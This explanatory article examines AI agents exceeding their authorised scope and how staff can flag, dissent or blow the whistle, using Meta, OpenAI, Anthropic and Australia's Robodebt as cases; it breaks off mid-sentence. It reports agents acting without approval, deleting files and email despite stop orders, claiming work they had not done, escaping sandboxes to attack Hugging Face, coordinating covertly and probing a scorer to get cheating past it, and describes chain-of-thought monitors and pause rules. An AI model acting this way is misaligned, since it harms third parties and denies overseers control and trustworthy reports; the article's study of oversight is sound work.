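# Who stops an AI system that exceeds its authorised scope, and how staff can raise the alarm without risking their careers

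## What exceeding authorised scope means, and who could stop it

Companies and governments hand a growing share of their work to automated systems, including AI agents. These are programs built on a language model that carry out tasks by themselves, such as reading files, sending messages or changing code. A system's authorised scope is the set of tasks, systems, data and decisions that the responsible people, or the law, have allowed it to handle. A system that acts outside this scope overreaches, whether or not harm follows. The first person to notice is often an employee with no power to stop it. Whether the organisation learns of the problem in time depends on whom that employee can tell and what consequences they would face for reporting it.

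In March 2026 a small overreach by an in-house AI agent led to a major security alert at Meta. An employee had posted a technical question on an internal forum, and a software engineer asked the agent to analyse it. The agent then posted an answer on the forum without the engineer's approval, according to the internal incident report described in The Information's *Inside Meta, a Rogue AI Agent Triggers Security Alert* (2026). The answer was meant only for the engineer, according to The Verge's *A rogue AI led to a serious security incident at Meta* (2026), and it was wrong. Engadget's *A Meta agentic AI sparked a security incident by acting without permission* reports that the employee who had asked the question followed the advice, and some engineers gained access to systems they were not cleared to see. Company and user data were exposed to them for almost two hours. Meta rated the incident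 SEV1, its second-highest severity level, and said that "no user data was mishandled". Its internal report listed other causes, which the press accounts do not specify.

Nobody had told Meta's agent to post its advice, so the post was unauthorised whether or not the advice was correct. If the advice had been correct, probably no one would have reported the post. Meta's spokesperson told The Verge that the agent had only answered a question, and that the engineer who acted on the answer could have checked it first. That is a fair point about the harm, since a person made the change that exposed the data.

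### Capability, permission and authorisation

Capability is what a system can technically do. Permission is what its accounts, credentials and access settings let it do. Authorisation is what a responsible person, or the law, has allowed it to do in the case at hand. Meta's agent could write a forum post and its access evidently let it publish one, but the engineer had authorised only an analysis. VentureBeat inferred that the agent held valid credentials and passed every identity check, although Meta had published no forensic account at the time. If so, the agent exceeded its authorisation without breaking any access control. Afterwards, Meta's systems also permitted engineers to read data for two hours that no one had authorised them to read.

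What a system is authorised to do depends on the setting, even when its abilities stay the same. *ARC* (2026), a proposed scheme for governing robots, gives the example of a machine that can run by itself in a warehouse. Moving it to a care home does not change its abilities, but neither does the move authorise it to work as independently among frail residents. For software, *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes a research agent that can compose a valid order to a stockbroker but is not authorised to place one. Telling the agent in its instructions that it is "a research assistant" may steer its behaviour, but does not create an enforced limit.

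Even careful administrators would find it hard to make permissions match authorisation exactly. Wei and Xiong (2026) explain why in *Access Control for Agentic AI*: "Permissions name interfaces; authority describes consequences." Suppose a user wants a summary sent to Alice. The software turns this into a credential that allows the agent to send mail, and the mail service checks only that the credential is valid. No step enforces the original restriction, so a message to Bob would also pass. This was acceptable in older access control because trusted code determined in advance which requests a program would make, whereas an agent chooses its own requests as it runs.

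*Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines the idea precisely enough to test. An action is "overeager" if the user's request doesn't authorise it, explicitly or by implication, and it either changes something, such as a file or a network connection, or reads from a predefined list of sensitive places. Users rarely spell out everything they authorise, so the agent has to infer it. In one scenario, a user casually asks for a tidy-up of a folder with five files, two of them rubbish. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, completed the task but deleted all five files, including the only copy of the passwords for a live system.

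Qu and colleagues also ran Claude Code on pairs of scenarios that differed only in whether the request included a paragraph stating its scope. The agent overreached in 17.1% of runs without the paragraph and in none with it. Writing down the scope therefore helps, but they suspect that the agent was matching its actions against the text and had stopped judging the boundaries for itself.

A later test comes closer to what happened at Meta. Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, took 100 real coding sessions and had another AI model continue them in the user's place, asking only "how" and "why" questions and never requesting a change. GPT-5.6 Terra nevertheless edited, created or deleted files in 6 of the sessions, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 15 and Kimi K3 in 31. When asked how feasible something was, DeepSeek's model replied in one run: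 "It's fully feasible — I've implemented it locally." An AI judge produced these counts, and a human reviewer agreed with it on 7 of 10 sampled verdicts. In the other three, the reviewer did not think the edits, which were to comments or documentation, were worth counting, so the totals overstate how many sessions had consequential edits.

It is harder to say how often AI agents exceed their scope in ordinary business. IT Brew's *Most organizations have agents acting outside of intended scope* reports an August 2026 survey of 202 IT and security leaders, in which 65% said that an agent of theirs had acted outside its intended scope. Of those, 29.2% reported a measurable effect on the business. A security vendor commissioned the survey and has an interest in a high figure. The survey may be more useful for its finding that only 34.2% of the organisations check authorisation when an agent tries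 to act. Most of the rest rely on periodic reviews or standing permissions.

### Who can check a running system

If access controls fail to stop an AI system from exceeding its scope, someone must notice, and someone must have stop authority, the power to pause or end the system's activity without first getting another person's approval. Arrangements vary between organisations, but the usual candidates for these roles are listed below.

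| Checker | What they usually see | What they can usually stop |
|---|---|---|
| Operator, who gives the system its task | The request and the result, and the steps between if they watch | The current run, if the stop control works |
| On-call responder, the engineer on duty for alarms | Alarms, logs and damage in progress | The affected service or account |
| Safety team | Test results and patterns across many runs | A launch or a test, if the rules give the team a veto; otherwise it can only advise |
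| Manager | What staff report, alongside deadlines and costs | Their own team's use of the system |
| Board | What executives pass up | The whole programme, but seldom quickly |
| Outside assessor | Whatever the company agrees to open | Its own tests |
| Regulator | What the law makes companies report, and what inspections turn up | The product or the activity, where the law grants that power |

The operator is the natural first check because they know best what the request was, but they may be unable to halt the system. In February 2026 Summer Yue, who directs alignment research at Meta's superintelligence laboratory, asked an agent built on the open-source platform OpenClaw to review her inbox and to confirm with her before acting. By her account, which VentureBeat could not independently verify, it began deleting messages and continued after three written orders to stop, until she ran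 to another device and halted it there. She said the failure occurred because her safety instructions had dropped out of the agent's limited working memory.

Some overreach is also hard for the operator to notice. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants supervised an agent through a scripted day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond the day's goals. Some were visible acts, such as telephoning an airport when the task did not require it. Others were "data overreach", such as reading bank activity to help with a trip budget. Reading the data changes nothing, so the finished budget might look normal.

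An agent that stops to ask gives the operator a chance to decide, and the product's design matters a good deal. Qu and colleagues found overreach in 0.2 to 4.5% of runs with OpenHands, which asks before continuing, compared with 5.4 to 27.7% with three more permissive products. Relying on the model's own judgement about when to ask looks less safe. In *DelegationBench* (2026), every model stopped to ask the user less often when carrying out a task than it recommended asking when it was only judging whether someone should.

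On-call responders can act fast, but usually only after damage has occurred. The alert at Meta concerned exposed data, and an unapproved forum post alone would probably not have triggered one. An outside assessor can also act fast when it runs the tests itself. In 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, discovered that agents in its cybersecurity tests had engaged in sustained, potentially harmful activity aimed at real people and organisations, and it contained the incident within roughly an hour (Ortutay, 2026, *Meta says its AI model hacked another company*). The institute could end the tests because it was running them. An assessor who finds the same behaviour in a company's own deployment generally has to persuade the company to act. Assessors can also cause incidents. In a separate case that Meta disclosed in August 2026, a mistake in the set-up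 of an outside firm's test gave one of Meta's models access to the internet, where it broke into a third party's service.

Boards and senior managers have the widest power to stop a system but the least direct view of it, so they depend on what staff report. Morrison and Milliken point out in *Sounds of Silence*, a short version of their 2000 paper on silence in organisations, that top managers may mistake silence from staff for agreement and success. Even when staff can see what a system is doing, someone with the authority to stop it must still decide to do so. OpenAI's staff saw the activity of the agents that intruded into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, but the tests continued.

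### Flagging, dissent and whistleblowing

Flagging means reporting suspected overreach to someone whose job includes acting on it. In a routine case, an engineer files a note that the agent posted without approval, and the team that maintains the agent investigates much as it would any other fault. If the team lacks the authority or expertise to act, it passes the report to people who have it, either higher up or in another team. The engineer does not need to be certain or to accuse anyone.

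An employee uses a dissent procedure when the responsible person has heard their concern and disagrees. The employee records the disagreement in writing and receives a reasoned answer, usually from someone other than the manager who made the decision. This gives the employee standing, which means the organisation must consider the objection and answer it. Standing is weaker than stop authority because the organisation can reject the objection and keep the system running, but a written record of the objection remains.

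A whistleblower is an insider who discloses wrongdoing or danger to people who can act on it, inside or outside the organisation. Usually the person has concluded that the ordinary line of reporting will do nothing or is part of the problem. Research reviewed in *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin, 2003) found that whistleblowers' careers can suffer and that others sometimes regard them as traitors. Whistleblowing also tends to be slow, because an outsider has to reconstruct what a colleague would have understood quickly.

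An organisation that learns of overreach mainly from whistleblowers has usually either given staff nobody to tell or failed to answer them properly when they spoke up. The exception is an organisation whose leaders ordered the overreach or are hiding it, because those leaders would control any internal procedure. Good internal channels therefore reduce the need for outside disclosure but cannot remove it.

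### Why people who notice say nothing

Many employees who see a problem never report it, even informally. Morrison and Milliken trace this to two shared beliefs, that speaking up is dangerous and that it is futile. Managers reinforce both beliefs because they dislike criticism and trust it less when it comes from subordinates. Many also assume that those at the top know best and that disagreement is a sign of an unhealthy organisation. Staff then draw conclusions from little evidence. If someone objects to a plan and later misses a promotion, colleagues tell each other that the objection was the reason, whether or not it was. Similarly, a few ignored suggestions can persuade people that management ignores them all.

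Interviews by Milliken and colleagues add some detail to the first belief. Of 40 employees, 34 had at least once felt unable to raise an issue they thought important. When asked why, 30% mentioned fear of a label such as "troublemaker", 27.5% damage to relationships, 25% futility and 22.5% retaliation or punishment, with many giving more than one reason. The sample was small and drawn from part-time business students, so the exact order means little. But much of what these people feared can happen without anyone deciding on it. Colleagues stop sharing information and cooperating, the person's work gets worse, and eventually their career suffers. A rule against dismissing people who raise concerns would not prevent most of that. Retaliation here means any penalty for raising a concern, including a poor appraisal or exclusion from work.

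In a larger survey, the 2009 Cornell National Social Survey, 26% of respondents had withheld problems or ideas because raising them seemed futile, and 20% because they feared the consequences, according to a passage quoted in Lean Blog's *Is Fear the Only Reason Employees Don’t Speak Up at Work?* (2015). In one multinational company, futility was 1.8 times as common a reason as fear. Detert, Burris and Harrison add that both reasons apply to everyday problems, and that fear is not limited to allegations of crime or misconduct. The two bodies of evidence disagree less than they seem to, because the ranking depends on whether a damaged reputation or a lost friendship counts as a "consequence".

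People also stay quiet out of a milder reluctance, which they may not recognise as fear. Research by James Detert and Amy Edmondson, summarised in Ragan's *5 reasons employees keep their mouths shut*, found that speaking up can simply feel "wrong or out of place". That probably matters for AI agents, whose early oversteps tend to be small and arguable. A junior engineer who sees that an agent has posted on a forum without being asked may well think it is somebody else's business.

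Employees who fear penalties for speaking up need protection, while those who expect to be ignored need prompt replies, and neither remedy replaces the other. Queen's University's *Why employees hesitate to speak up at work* cites Canada's Phoenix pay system, which had cost the federal government $1.5 billion by the time of that article, as a case of silence. Employees there did raise alarms, but they were told they were not being "team players", which confirms both the fear of penalties and the belief that speaking up is futile.

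### Five questions for each case

The same five questions apply to a coding agent, a government debt system or an aircraft. Meta's incident answers some of them.

1. Who could see the overreach? The engineer who had asked for the analysis could, and so could anyone reading the forum, once the post was up.
2. Who understood it? The employee who followed the advice knew that it came from a bot, according to Meta, and did not know that it was wrong. Recognising the overreach took a different piece of knowledge, namely that the engineer had never approved the post.
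3. Where did the report go? Into Meta's process for security incidents, which treated the matter as serious once data was exposed. The accounts in The Verge and Engadget mention no earlier report about the post itself.
4. Who could stop the system? Someone closed the access within two hours. Neither account says who, or whether anyone also paused the agent.
5. What happened to the person who spoke? Neither account identifies one. Meta did comment in public on the engineer who had acted on the advice, saying that the incident would not have happened had that person "known better", and colleagues with a mistake of their own to report could read that too.

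## OpenAI, May to July 2026: staff saw the agents' activity and the tests continued

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI staff had noticed agents exceeding their scope in late May and again in late June. Most public information about the May and June sightings comes from OpenAI's technical report of 26 August 2026, which gives the times of many of the agents' actions to the minute but contains very little about the people who were watching them.

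The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measures how well a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. AI companies run such tests before a release to decide what safeguards a model needs. OpenAI wanted to measure its models' full hacking ability, so it left off the filters that normally block customers from using them for hacking. For safety, it intended each agent to work alone in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer with no internet access. Some of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells. Most ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained to be unusually persistent and never intended to release.

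The tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, some of which may be impossible. Agents that were stuck looked for other ways to pass. Between May and July, agents in training and testing used a shared software-package service as a message board, exploited flaws in it to reach the internet, and used login details left exposed online to enter outside systems. They could leave notes for one another without breaking in because OpenAI had given them credentials to write to the service, though nobody had authorised them to communicate with each other.

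Overreach is unusually hard to recognise in a hacking test, since the authorised work already looks like an attack.

### Late May: a team sees the message board

On 12 May, during a training run, an agent left the first message, asking whether any other agent had a file it lacked. By 26 May agents had reached the internet. Around the same time, according to OpenAI, an internal team saw instances of disallowed internet access and an agent using the message board.

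OpenAI has published almost nothing else about this sighting. The team could see the overreach, but it is unclear how much the team understood. The word "disallowed" may be the team's own judgement from May or OpenAI's wording from August. OpenAI has not named the team or said whether it told anyone, whether it could have stopped the run, or what happened to its members. The leaders of incident response still did not know about the board in early July.

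The delay mattered because the models were still in training. OpenAI was using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts and so makes it more likely to repeat whatever it did in them. OpenAI later reviewed one of the research model's training runs and found that the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication, such as passing data to other agents, had risen sharply during the run. The agents that set up a new message board in July came from a model that had trained while the first board and the internet access were available. If someone had flagged the activity in May, the training team might have repaired the environment before the model learned more of this behaviour.

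An inquiry into disallowed internet access would also have had a fair chance of finding another incident. On 26 May, agents in unrelated research used exposed credentials to write files to Hugging Face itself. OpenAI has found no evidence that this was connected to the July break-in, but it was an early case of OpenAI's agents using strangers' accounts on an outside platform.

### 27 June: on-call staff let the evaluation run

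On 26 June agents in an ExploitGym evaluation gained administrator control of the package service. The next day a cybersecurity monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity inside its research network. Responders traced the activity to the evaluation and found that the agents were using the service as an improvised message board and as a route to other parts of the network. The on-call staff then "advised that stopping the evaluation run was not required", in OpenAI's words.

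The tool raised an alarm that day, and staff investigated promptly and found the true source. They understood much of what was happening, but probably not all of it, since OpenAI mentions evidence of the agents' administrator access only in its account of the next investigation, in July. They either did not recognise that agents meant to be isolated should not have been communicating with each other at all, or did not act on it.

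OpenAI has not explained the advice. One plausible reason is that security responders mostly look for intruders, and what looked like hacking here came from the company's own hacking test. Someone who studies model behaviour might have found the same facts alarming, but OpenAI's account does not mention anyone passing the finding to such a person.

It is also unclear who could have stopped the test. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the on-call staff "determined" that the evaluation could go on, whereas OpenAI says they "advised" that it could. If the staff made the decision, they had the authority to stop the test and chose not to. If they only advised, someone else had the final say, perhaps the researchers running the test, and the staff may have doubted that they could halt another team's work. OpenAI has not described any objection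 to the decision, so there is no known dissenter whose later treatment could answer the fifth question.

The agents kept their administrator access for another week.

### 5 to 7 July: an outage, a repair and a restart

Late on 4 July the agents' traffic overwhelmed the package service and it stopped working. An alarm went off on 5 July, and OpenAI opened a security incident. This time responders found an administrator-level break-in. They took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the flaw the agents had used and rebuilt the service. On 6 July OpenAI told the software's developer about the flaw, and on 7 July the cybersecurity evaluations resumed.

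This would have been a quick and respectable repair for an ordinary break-in, and it also wiped the message board as a side effect. OpenAI says that the board's existence, and the significance of agents communicating through it, "were not apparent" to the leaders responsible for detection and response. But eight days earlier, responders had connected the June alert to an improvised message board, and another team had seen the board in May. Two groups of employees had the information those leaders lacked, and either nobody passed it on or it did not register with the people who received it.

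Everyone who relied on the service could see the outage, and the responders could see the break-in that led to it. They understood the break-in as a software flaw, so the report went through the security process and to the software's developer. Nothing published suggests that it reached the people training the models. Responders were able to interrupt the agents by taking the service offline. OpenAI has not said who approved the restart, or whether that person knew about the May sighting or the June alert. Its account does not mention anyone who argued for waiting.

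The restart was probably the most important decision of these weeks. Fixing a flaw is enough when the danger is that someone will use it again, but these agents would return to the same tasks, some of them impossible, with the same training and a habit of looking for ways around obstacles. They regained internet access just after midnight UTC on 8 July and had a new message board by that afternoon.

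### 8 to 19 July: Hugging Face sees the attack first

From 11 to 13 July the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, copied some private data and downloaded four private code repositories. METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, later investigated the agents' behaviour together. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents used the message board in this period and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack.

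Nobody at OpenAI was watching closely enough to notice. The agents' software recorded their reasoning in words, and one agent noted that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized" and carried on. OpenAI already had chain-of-thought monitors, which are AI systems that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct. They covered many of its main training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not these tests. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a post published alongside the technical report, estimates that the company's current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be too optimistic, because OpenAI had by then improved its monitors' ability to recognise the behaviour that occurred in this incident.

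Hugging Face's security team noticed the intrusion and contained it. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) recounts that the company reported the attack to the local police before it knew where the attack had come from. It announced the attack publicly on 16 July. Hugging Face's staff could see the damage, had the authority to shut the attacker out, and took no obvious career risk by raising the alarm, since they were reporting an outsider. By contrast, an OpenAI employee who wanted the evaluation stopped would have been asking to halt a colleague's project.

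On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later, OpenAI learned that its own agents were responsible. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI made this discovery a week after the break-in.

OpenAI found the answer through a separate alert. At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity involving the package service, this time because agents were attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure. Responders began to stop the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, about five and a half hours later. In the meantime, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, and took control of a research cluster. Once responders understood the situation, they clearly had the authority to stop the runs, but no single switch for doing so.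 On 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down all work using that family of research models. They then found another version and shut it down on 29 July.

In the first public statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) credited its security team with discovering the activity internally, but did not mention the sighting in May or the alert in June. OpenAI acknowledged the early signals in two publications on 26 August. It wrote in the technical report that some of them "could have triggered an earlier response", but used "should have" instead of "could have" in the blog post.

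### Did fear keep anyone quiet?

No public evidence shows that an employee kept quiet between May and July for fear of a penalty. The evidence points to more ordinary problems: people disagreed about, or never worked out, what the agents' messages meant; no team was clearly responsible for the issue, which fell between security and the study of model behaviour; and it was unclear who could stop a run or approve its restart. OpenAI effectively acknowledged these gaps by directing its remedies at them.

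Fear remains a possible explanation, though. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains that the technical report contains essentially no reasoning from OpenAI's employees. This is a serious omission for anyone trying to learn from the case. OpenAI's published account would look the same whether the team in May thought the message board was a curiosity, told a manager who dismissed it, or decided that raising it would annoy people with a deadline.

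There is better evidence that some warnings were futile. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) quotes a New York Times report about two employees who emailed top executives months before the attack, worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible to release the models on time, and the employees said that no new security measures followed. The newspaper saw the messages, but its account of what happened next comes from unnamed workers.

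The two employees did get an answer, so The New York Times was slightly unfair to write that executives "ignored" them. But the answer was about the schedule, and their worry was about monitoring. Under a dissent procedure, someone would have had to explain in writing why it was acceptable to run these tests without monitors. The lack of monitoring also let the July attack go unseen.

The passage Marcus quotes does not mention any punishment of the two. Researchers who had worked on the investigation were dismissed only later, so their dismissal cannot explain anyone's silence in the spring and summer. Whether the law would have protected staff who reported the early signs outside the company is a separate question. Colleagues may have learned from the emails that the release date would take priority over objections about testing, but there is no evidence that the team in May or the on-call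 staff in June knew of that reply.

### What the outside investigators could examine

METR's inquiry is the main independent check on OpenAI's account, but it barely covers the staff's decisions. OpenAI limited it to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the records investigators read dated from 7 July or later. It did not cover the training runs in May or OpenAI's own investigation and planned remedies. OpenAI remains the only source for what staff saw on 26 May and why they let the evaluation continue on 27 June.

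Three people, two from METR and one from Redwood, did the work over six days at OpenAI's offices. They had about 1,300 extremely long records of individual agents' actions and reasoning, and gave much of the reading to what they call "often-unreliable AI agents". Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, add that much of this analysis was done by Sol, an AI model that had taken part in the incident. The investigators had no access to the unreleased model that powered 95% of the agents. The counts of 1,200 and 700 are therefore best read as estimates, though nothing suggests they are badly wrong.

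Under the terms of access, OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report, and it limited direct quotation of the agents' reasoning to thirty excerpts. The investigators say that, apart from what they note in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They also acknowledge that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some judgement calls in drafting and editing, but they stand by their findings.

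METR and Redwood's finding about why the agents attacked Hugging Face bears on how much anyone could have understood in June. OpenAI first said that the agents broke in to obtain solutions to the test. METR and Redwood found that the agents had already worked out how to produce the answers. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, because they expected it to reject answers obtained by cheating. OpenAI's scorer did not in fact check for cheating. The investigators themselves did not understand the incident well until late. Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, wrote that their understanding "shifted greatly" during the last visit, when they received a much fuller set of records.

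Three specialists with weeks of hindsight needed a third visit to work out what the agents were doing and why, so an on-call engineer with one alert could not have been expected to do so. A sensible rule for stopping a system therefore cannot require staff to understand its behaviour first.

### The new rules for stopping a run

OpenAI's plan extends the company's existing plan for safety incidents with a procedure for misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour that departs from what the developers intended. OpenAI published the new plan in August, when parts of it were in force and others were still in development.

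| Rule | What it is meant to settle | Where its absence showed |
|---|---|---|
| Severity triggers | Which behaviours staff must escalate, and what response each level requires. Examples include unauthorised coordination between agents and attempts to get around a boundary | In June, when responders found the message board and let the test run |
| Response ownership | Which security, safety and other teams must take part | In July, when the responsible leaders did not know about the board |
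| Decision rights | Who may pause or end a run, isolate systems, notify outsiders and approve a restart | On 7 July, when the evaluations resumed |
| Escalation protocol | How staff handle warnings from monitors and from employees | In May, when a team's observation did not reach those leaders |

In the plan, OpenAI promises to name the teams responsible for a response. It has not published the names or said whether an individual in each team will be accountable.

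OpenAI aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes after a chain-of-thought monitor detects something concerning. The most severe alerts, such as those for a breach of a critical security boundary, page responders at any hour, and the responders can end the experiment. If they cannot "conclusively determine" within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It is also building a way to end tests automatically when nobody answers a page, and tools that can halt every run of a given type at once.

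The main change is that a severe alert now stops a test unless somebody can show that the alert is wrong. In June, as far as outsiders can tell, a test continued unless somebody made a case for stopping it. The new rule also makes it easier for a junior responder to pause an important project, because they can follow the rule without having to accuse a colleague of recklessness. OpenAI will lose some research time, since monitors raise false alarms and half an hour is short.

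### Would the rule have stopped the evaluation in June?

The June alert might not have qualified for the 30-minute rule, because it came from a network security tool and OpenAI describes the rule in connection with its chain-of-thought monitors. Even if the rule covers both, it applies only to the most severe alerts. OpenAI lists unauthorised coordination between agents as a trigger, but has not published what severity level it will assign.

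If the alert did qualify, the responders would have had 30 minutes to show that it was a false positive, and the outcome would have depended on how they interpreted that term. On a strict reading, the alert was correct because the suspicious activity was real, so they would have had to pause. On a looser reading, it was a false positive because the activity had a harmless explanation: it was part of a hacking test. They seem to have reached roughly that conclusion in June without any rule. A time limit helps people who are undecided, but the published account doesn't suggest that these responders were undecided.

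The severity triggers would therefore have mattered more than the time limit. The responders had already identified the message board. If the rules had banned communication between agents in separate sandboxes and required a pause whenever it occurred, that finding would have required a pause without the responders having to judge how dangerous the message board was.

A pause would also have had to last until someone understood the problem. In July the evaluations stopped for about two days, then resumed with a repaired service and the same agents. If responders had paused the test on 27 June, fixed the flaw and restarted on 29 June, the agents might well have found another way out, as they did on 8 July. The rule on who may approve a restart is therefore at least as important as the rule on pausing, and it would work better if it required that person to read the earlier alerts.

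The time limit would have made a clearer difference on 19 July. With 30 minutes for the notification and another 30 for the decision, responders would have paused the runs by about 13:00 UTC. The first credential theft that OpenAI lists after that day's alert happened at 14:43.

None of this would have helped the team much in May, when they had seen the agents' activity but had no alarm. The plan provides for staff to triage and escalate "employee detection of misaligned behavior" appropriately. It sets no deadline for answering the employee and does not describe what employees can do if the answer is no. An engineer who noticed another message board would have clearer instructions about whom to tell, but no published assurance of a reply.

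### Anthropic: three intrusions that nobody had noticed

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to review its own cybersecurity tests for similar problems. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the review, which began on 23 July and covered 141,006 test runs. It found three incidents, involving six runs, in which a Claude model had broken into a real organisation's systems. The earliest dated from April. In the most serious one, Claude reached a database containing several hundred rows of a company's live data.

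A misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that provided the test environment, had left an internet connection open, and Claude used it rather than forcing its way out of a sandbox. Anthropic's instructions had told the model that it was in a simulation with no internet access, and it mostly took the real systems it found for part of the exercise. From April to July neither company knew about the connection, and the two victims that Anthropic was able to reach had not noticed the break-ins.

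In Anthropic's case, nobody had seen anything to escalate, so clearer decision rights and better protection for people who speak up would have made no difference. Anthropic lists checks that could have helped, including testing every route to the internet before a test begins, watching the logs as it runs and reading the records more thoroughly afterwards. OpenAI needed such checks too, but it had also received warnings from its own staff and tools and continued the tests.

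Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations on the same day its reviewers found records suggesting that Claude might have reached the internet. It did not identify the three intrusions until the next day, so it acted on suspicion, much as OpenAI now asks responders to do under its 30-minute rule. Anthropic's decision was easier than the one OpenAI's on-call staff had faced in June, because the industry had learned two days before Anthropic acted what an agent with unexpected internet access could do, and Anthropic's reviewers were looking specifically for such access.

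This account is Anthropic's own, and it stresses the ways its case was milder than OpenAI's. The company presents its review as proactive, which is true in that no victim had complained. But it started the review only after a competitor was publicly embarrassed, about three months after the first intrusion. Anthropic informed Irregular and began contacting the three organisations on 27 July. When it published its findings three days later, it was still trying to reach one of them.

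## Robodebt: an automated system without legal authority, and the staff who objected

Robodebt, an automated system that the Australian government used to claim back welfare payments, exceeded a limit that only Parliament could change, whereas OpenAI had set the limits its agents exceeded and could have changed them. Robodebt ran from July 2015 to November 2019, according to the Australian Public Service Commission's *Taskforce establishment and inquiry outcomes*, and demanded money from hundreds of thousands of people, many of whom owed nothing. It compared two sets of records and divided one number by another, without using AI. The staff who objected understood how it worked, so the difficulty of the technology cannot explain why they failed to stop it.

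Two departments shared responsibility for Robodebt. The Department of Human Services (DHS), which ran the Centrelink welfare offices, designed and operated the system. The Department of Social Services (DSS) handled welfare policy and the legislation behind it. Most of the evidence about what their staff knew comes from the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, and from a later investigation by the federal anti-corruption commission.

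### How averaging produced false debts

The Social Security Act 1991 ties a person's payment to what they earned in each fortnight, so that someone with no income gets help while they need it. But employers reported earnings to the tax office for longer periods, sometimes only for the whole year. According to the Royal Commission's overview, reprinted in the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), DHS's system divided the employer's total evenly among the fortnights in the period the employer had stated, and assumed that the person had earned that amount in each one. Officials called this income averaging, or "smoothing". If the person did not answer DHS's letter, or could not disprove the figures, the system raised a debt.

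Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 from July to December, the first half of the Australian tax year, and then loses her job. She claims no benefits while she is working. From January to June she earns nothing, tells Centrelink so and receives A$600 a fortnight. For simplicity, assume the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$100 in a fortnight. Her employer reports A$26,000 for the year, and the system divides that amount by 26.

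| Per fortnight | July to December | January to June |
|---|---|---|
| What she earned | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| What the system assumes she earned | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit she received | None | A$600 |
| Benefit due on the assumed earnings | None claimed | A$150 |
| Apparent overpayment | None | A$450 |

She owes nothing, but the apparent overpayment over 13 fortnights comes to A$5,850. The 10% penalty that DHS added to debts brings her bill to A$6,435.

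She might well log in and confirm the annual figure of A$26,000, since it is correct, but that would not help her because the error lies in how the system spreads the money over the year. The Royal Commission found that people did confirm such figures, and that DHS did not warn them how it would use their answers. If the employer had reported the exact dates she worked, the averaged figure would have matched her real earnings and no debt would have appeared, but employers did not have to report them. Peter Whiteford, who analysed the scheme's data for the Royal Commission, points out in The Conversation that students were especially exposed because the academic year and the tax year do not coincide.

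Before Robodebt, DHS had compared its records with the tax office's for years, but a mismatch only started an inquiry. Compliance officers reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year, contacting the person and, if necessary, asking the employer for details of each payment. Robodebt was to cover 866,857 cases from three tax years, mostly online, and recipients had to prove what they had earned up to five years earlier. DHS's own website had told them to keep payslips for six months. Automation removed the officers who had applied the legal limit to each case as part of their ordinary work.

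### The 2014 advice and the brief to the minister

DSS officials saw the legal problem before anyone built the system. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) quotes their emails, and those of their DHS counterparts, at length. Of two DSS officials who heard the idea in October 2014, one recalled finding it laughable and the other recalled thinking it so bad that he wanted to swear, but neither told DHS.

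On 7 November 2014 David Mason, an acting director in the policy branch of the Department of Social Services (DSS), advised in writing that income averaging "does not accord with legislation" and that the department could not let a debt calculated this way "reach a tribunal". On 18 December Simon Jordan, an in-house lawyer, gave more cautious one-sentence advice that such a debt "may not be derived consistently with the legislative framework". Both men sent their advice to the colleague who had requested it. Murray Kimber, a branch manager, had already told senior colleagues that DSS would take the idea "off the table", but nobody told the Department of Human Services (DHS) before Christmas.

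Scott Morrison, later prime minister, became Minister for Social Services on 23 December 2014 and asked DHS for ways to protect welfare spending. DHS proposed averaging, with estimated savings of A$1.2 billion. DSS now objected plainly, telling DHS in written comments on 20 January 2015 that the proposal was "not supported by current policy or legislation". Mark Withnell, the DHS general manager in charge of the proposal, passed the comments to two colleagues with the words "DO NOT FORWARD".

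The legal warning dropped out of the proposal on the afternoon of 22 January:

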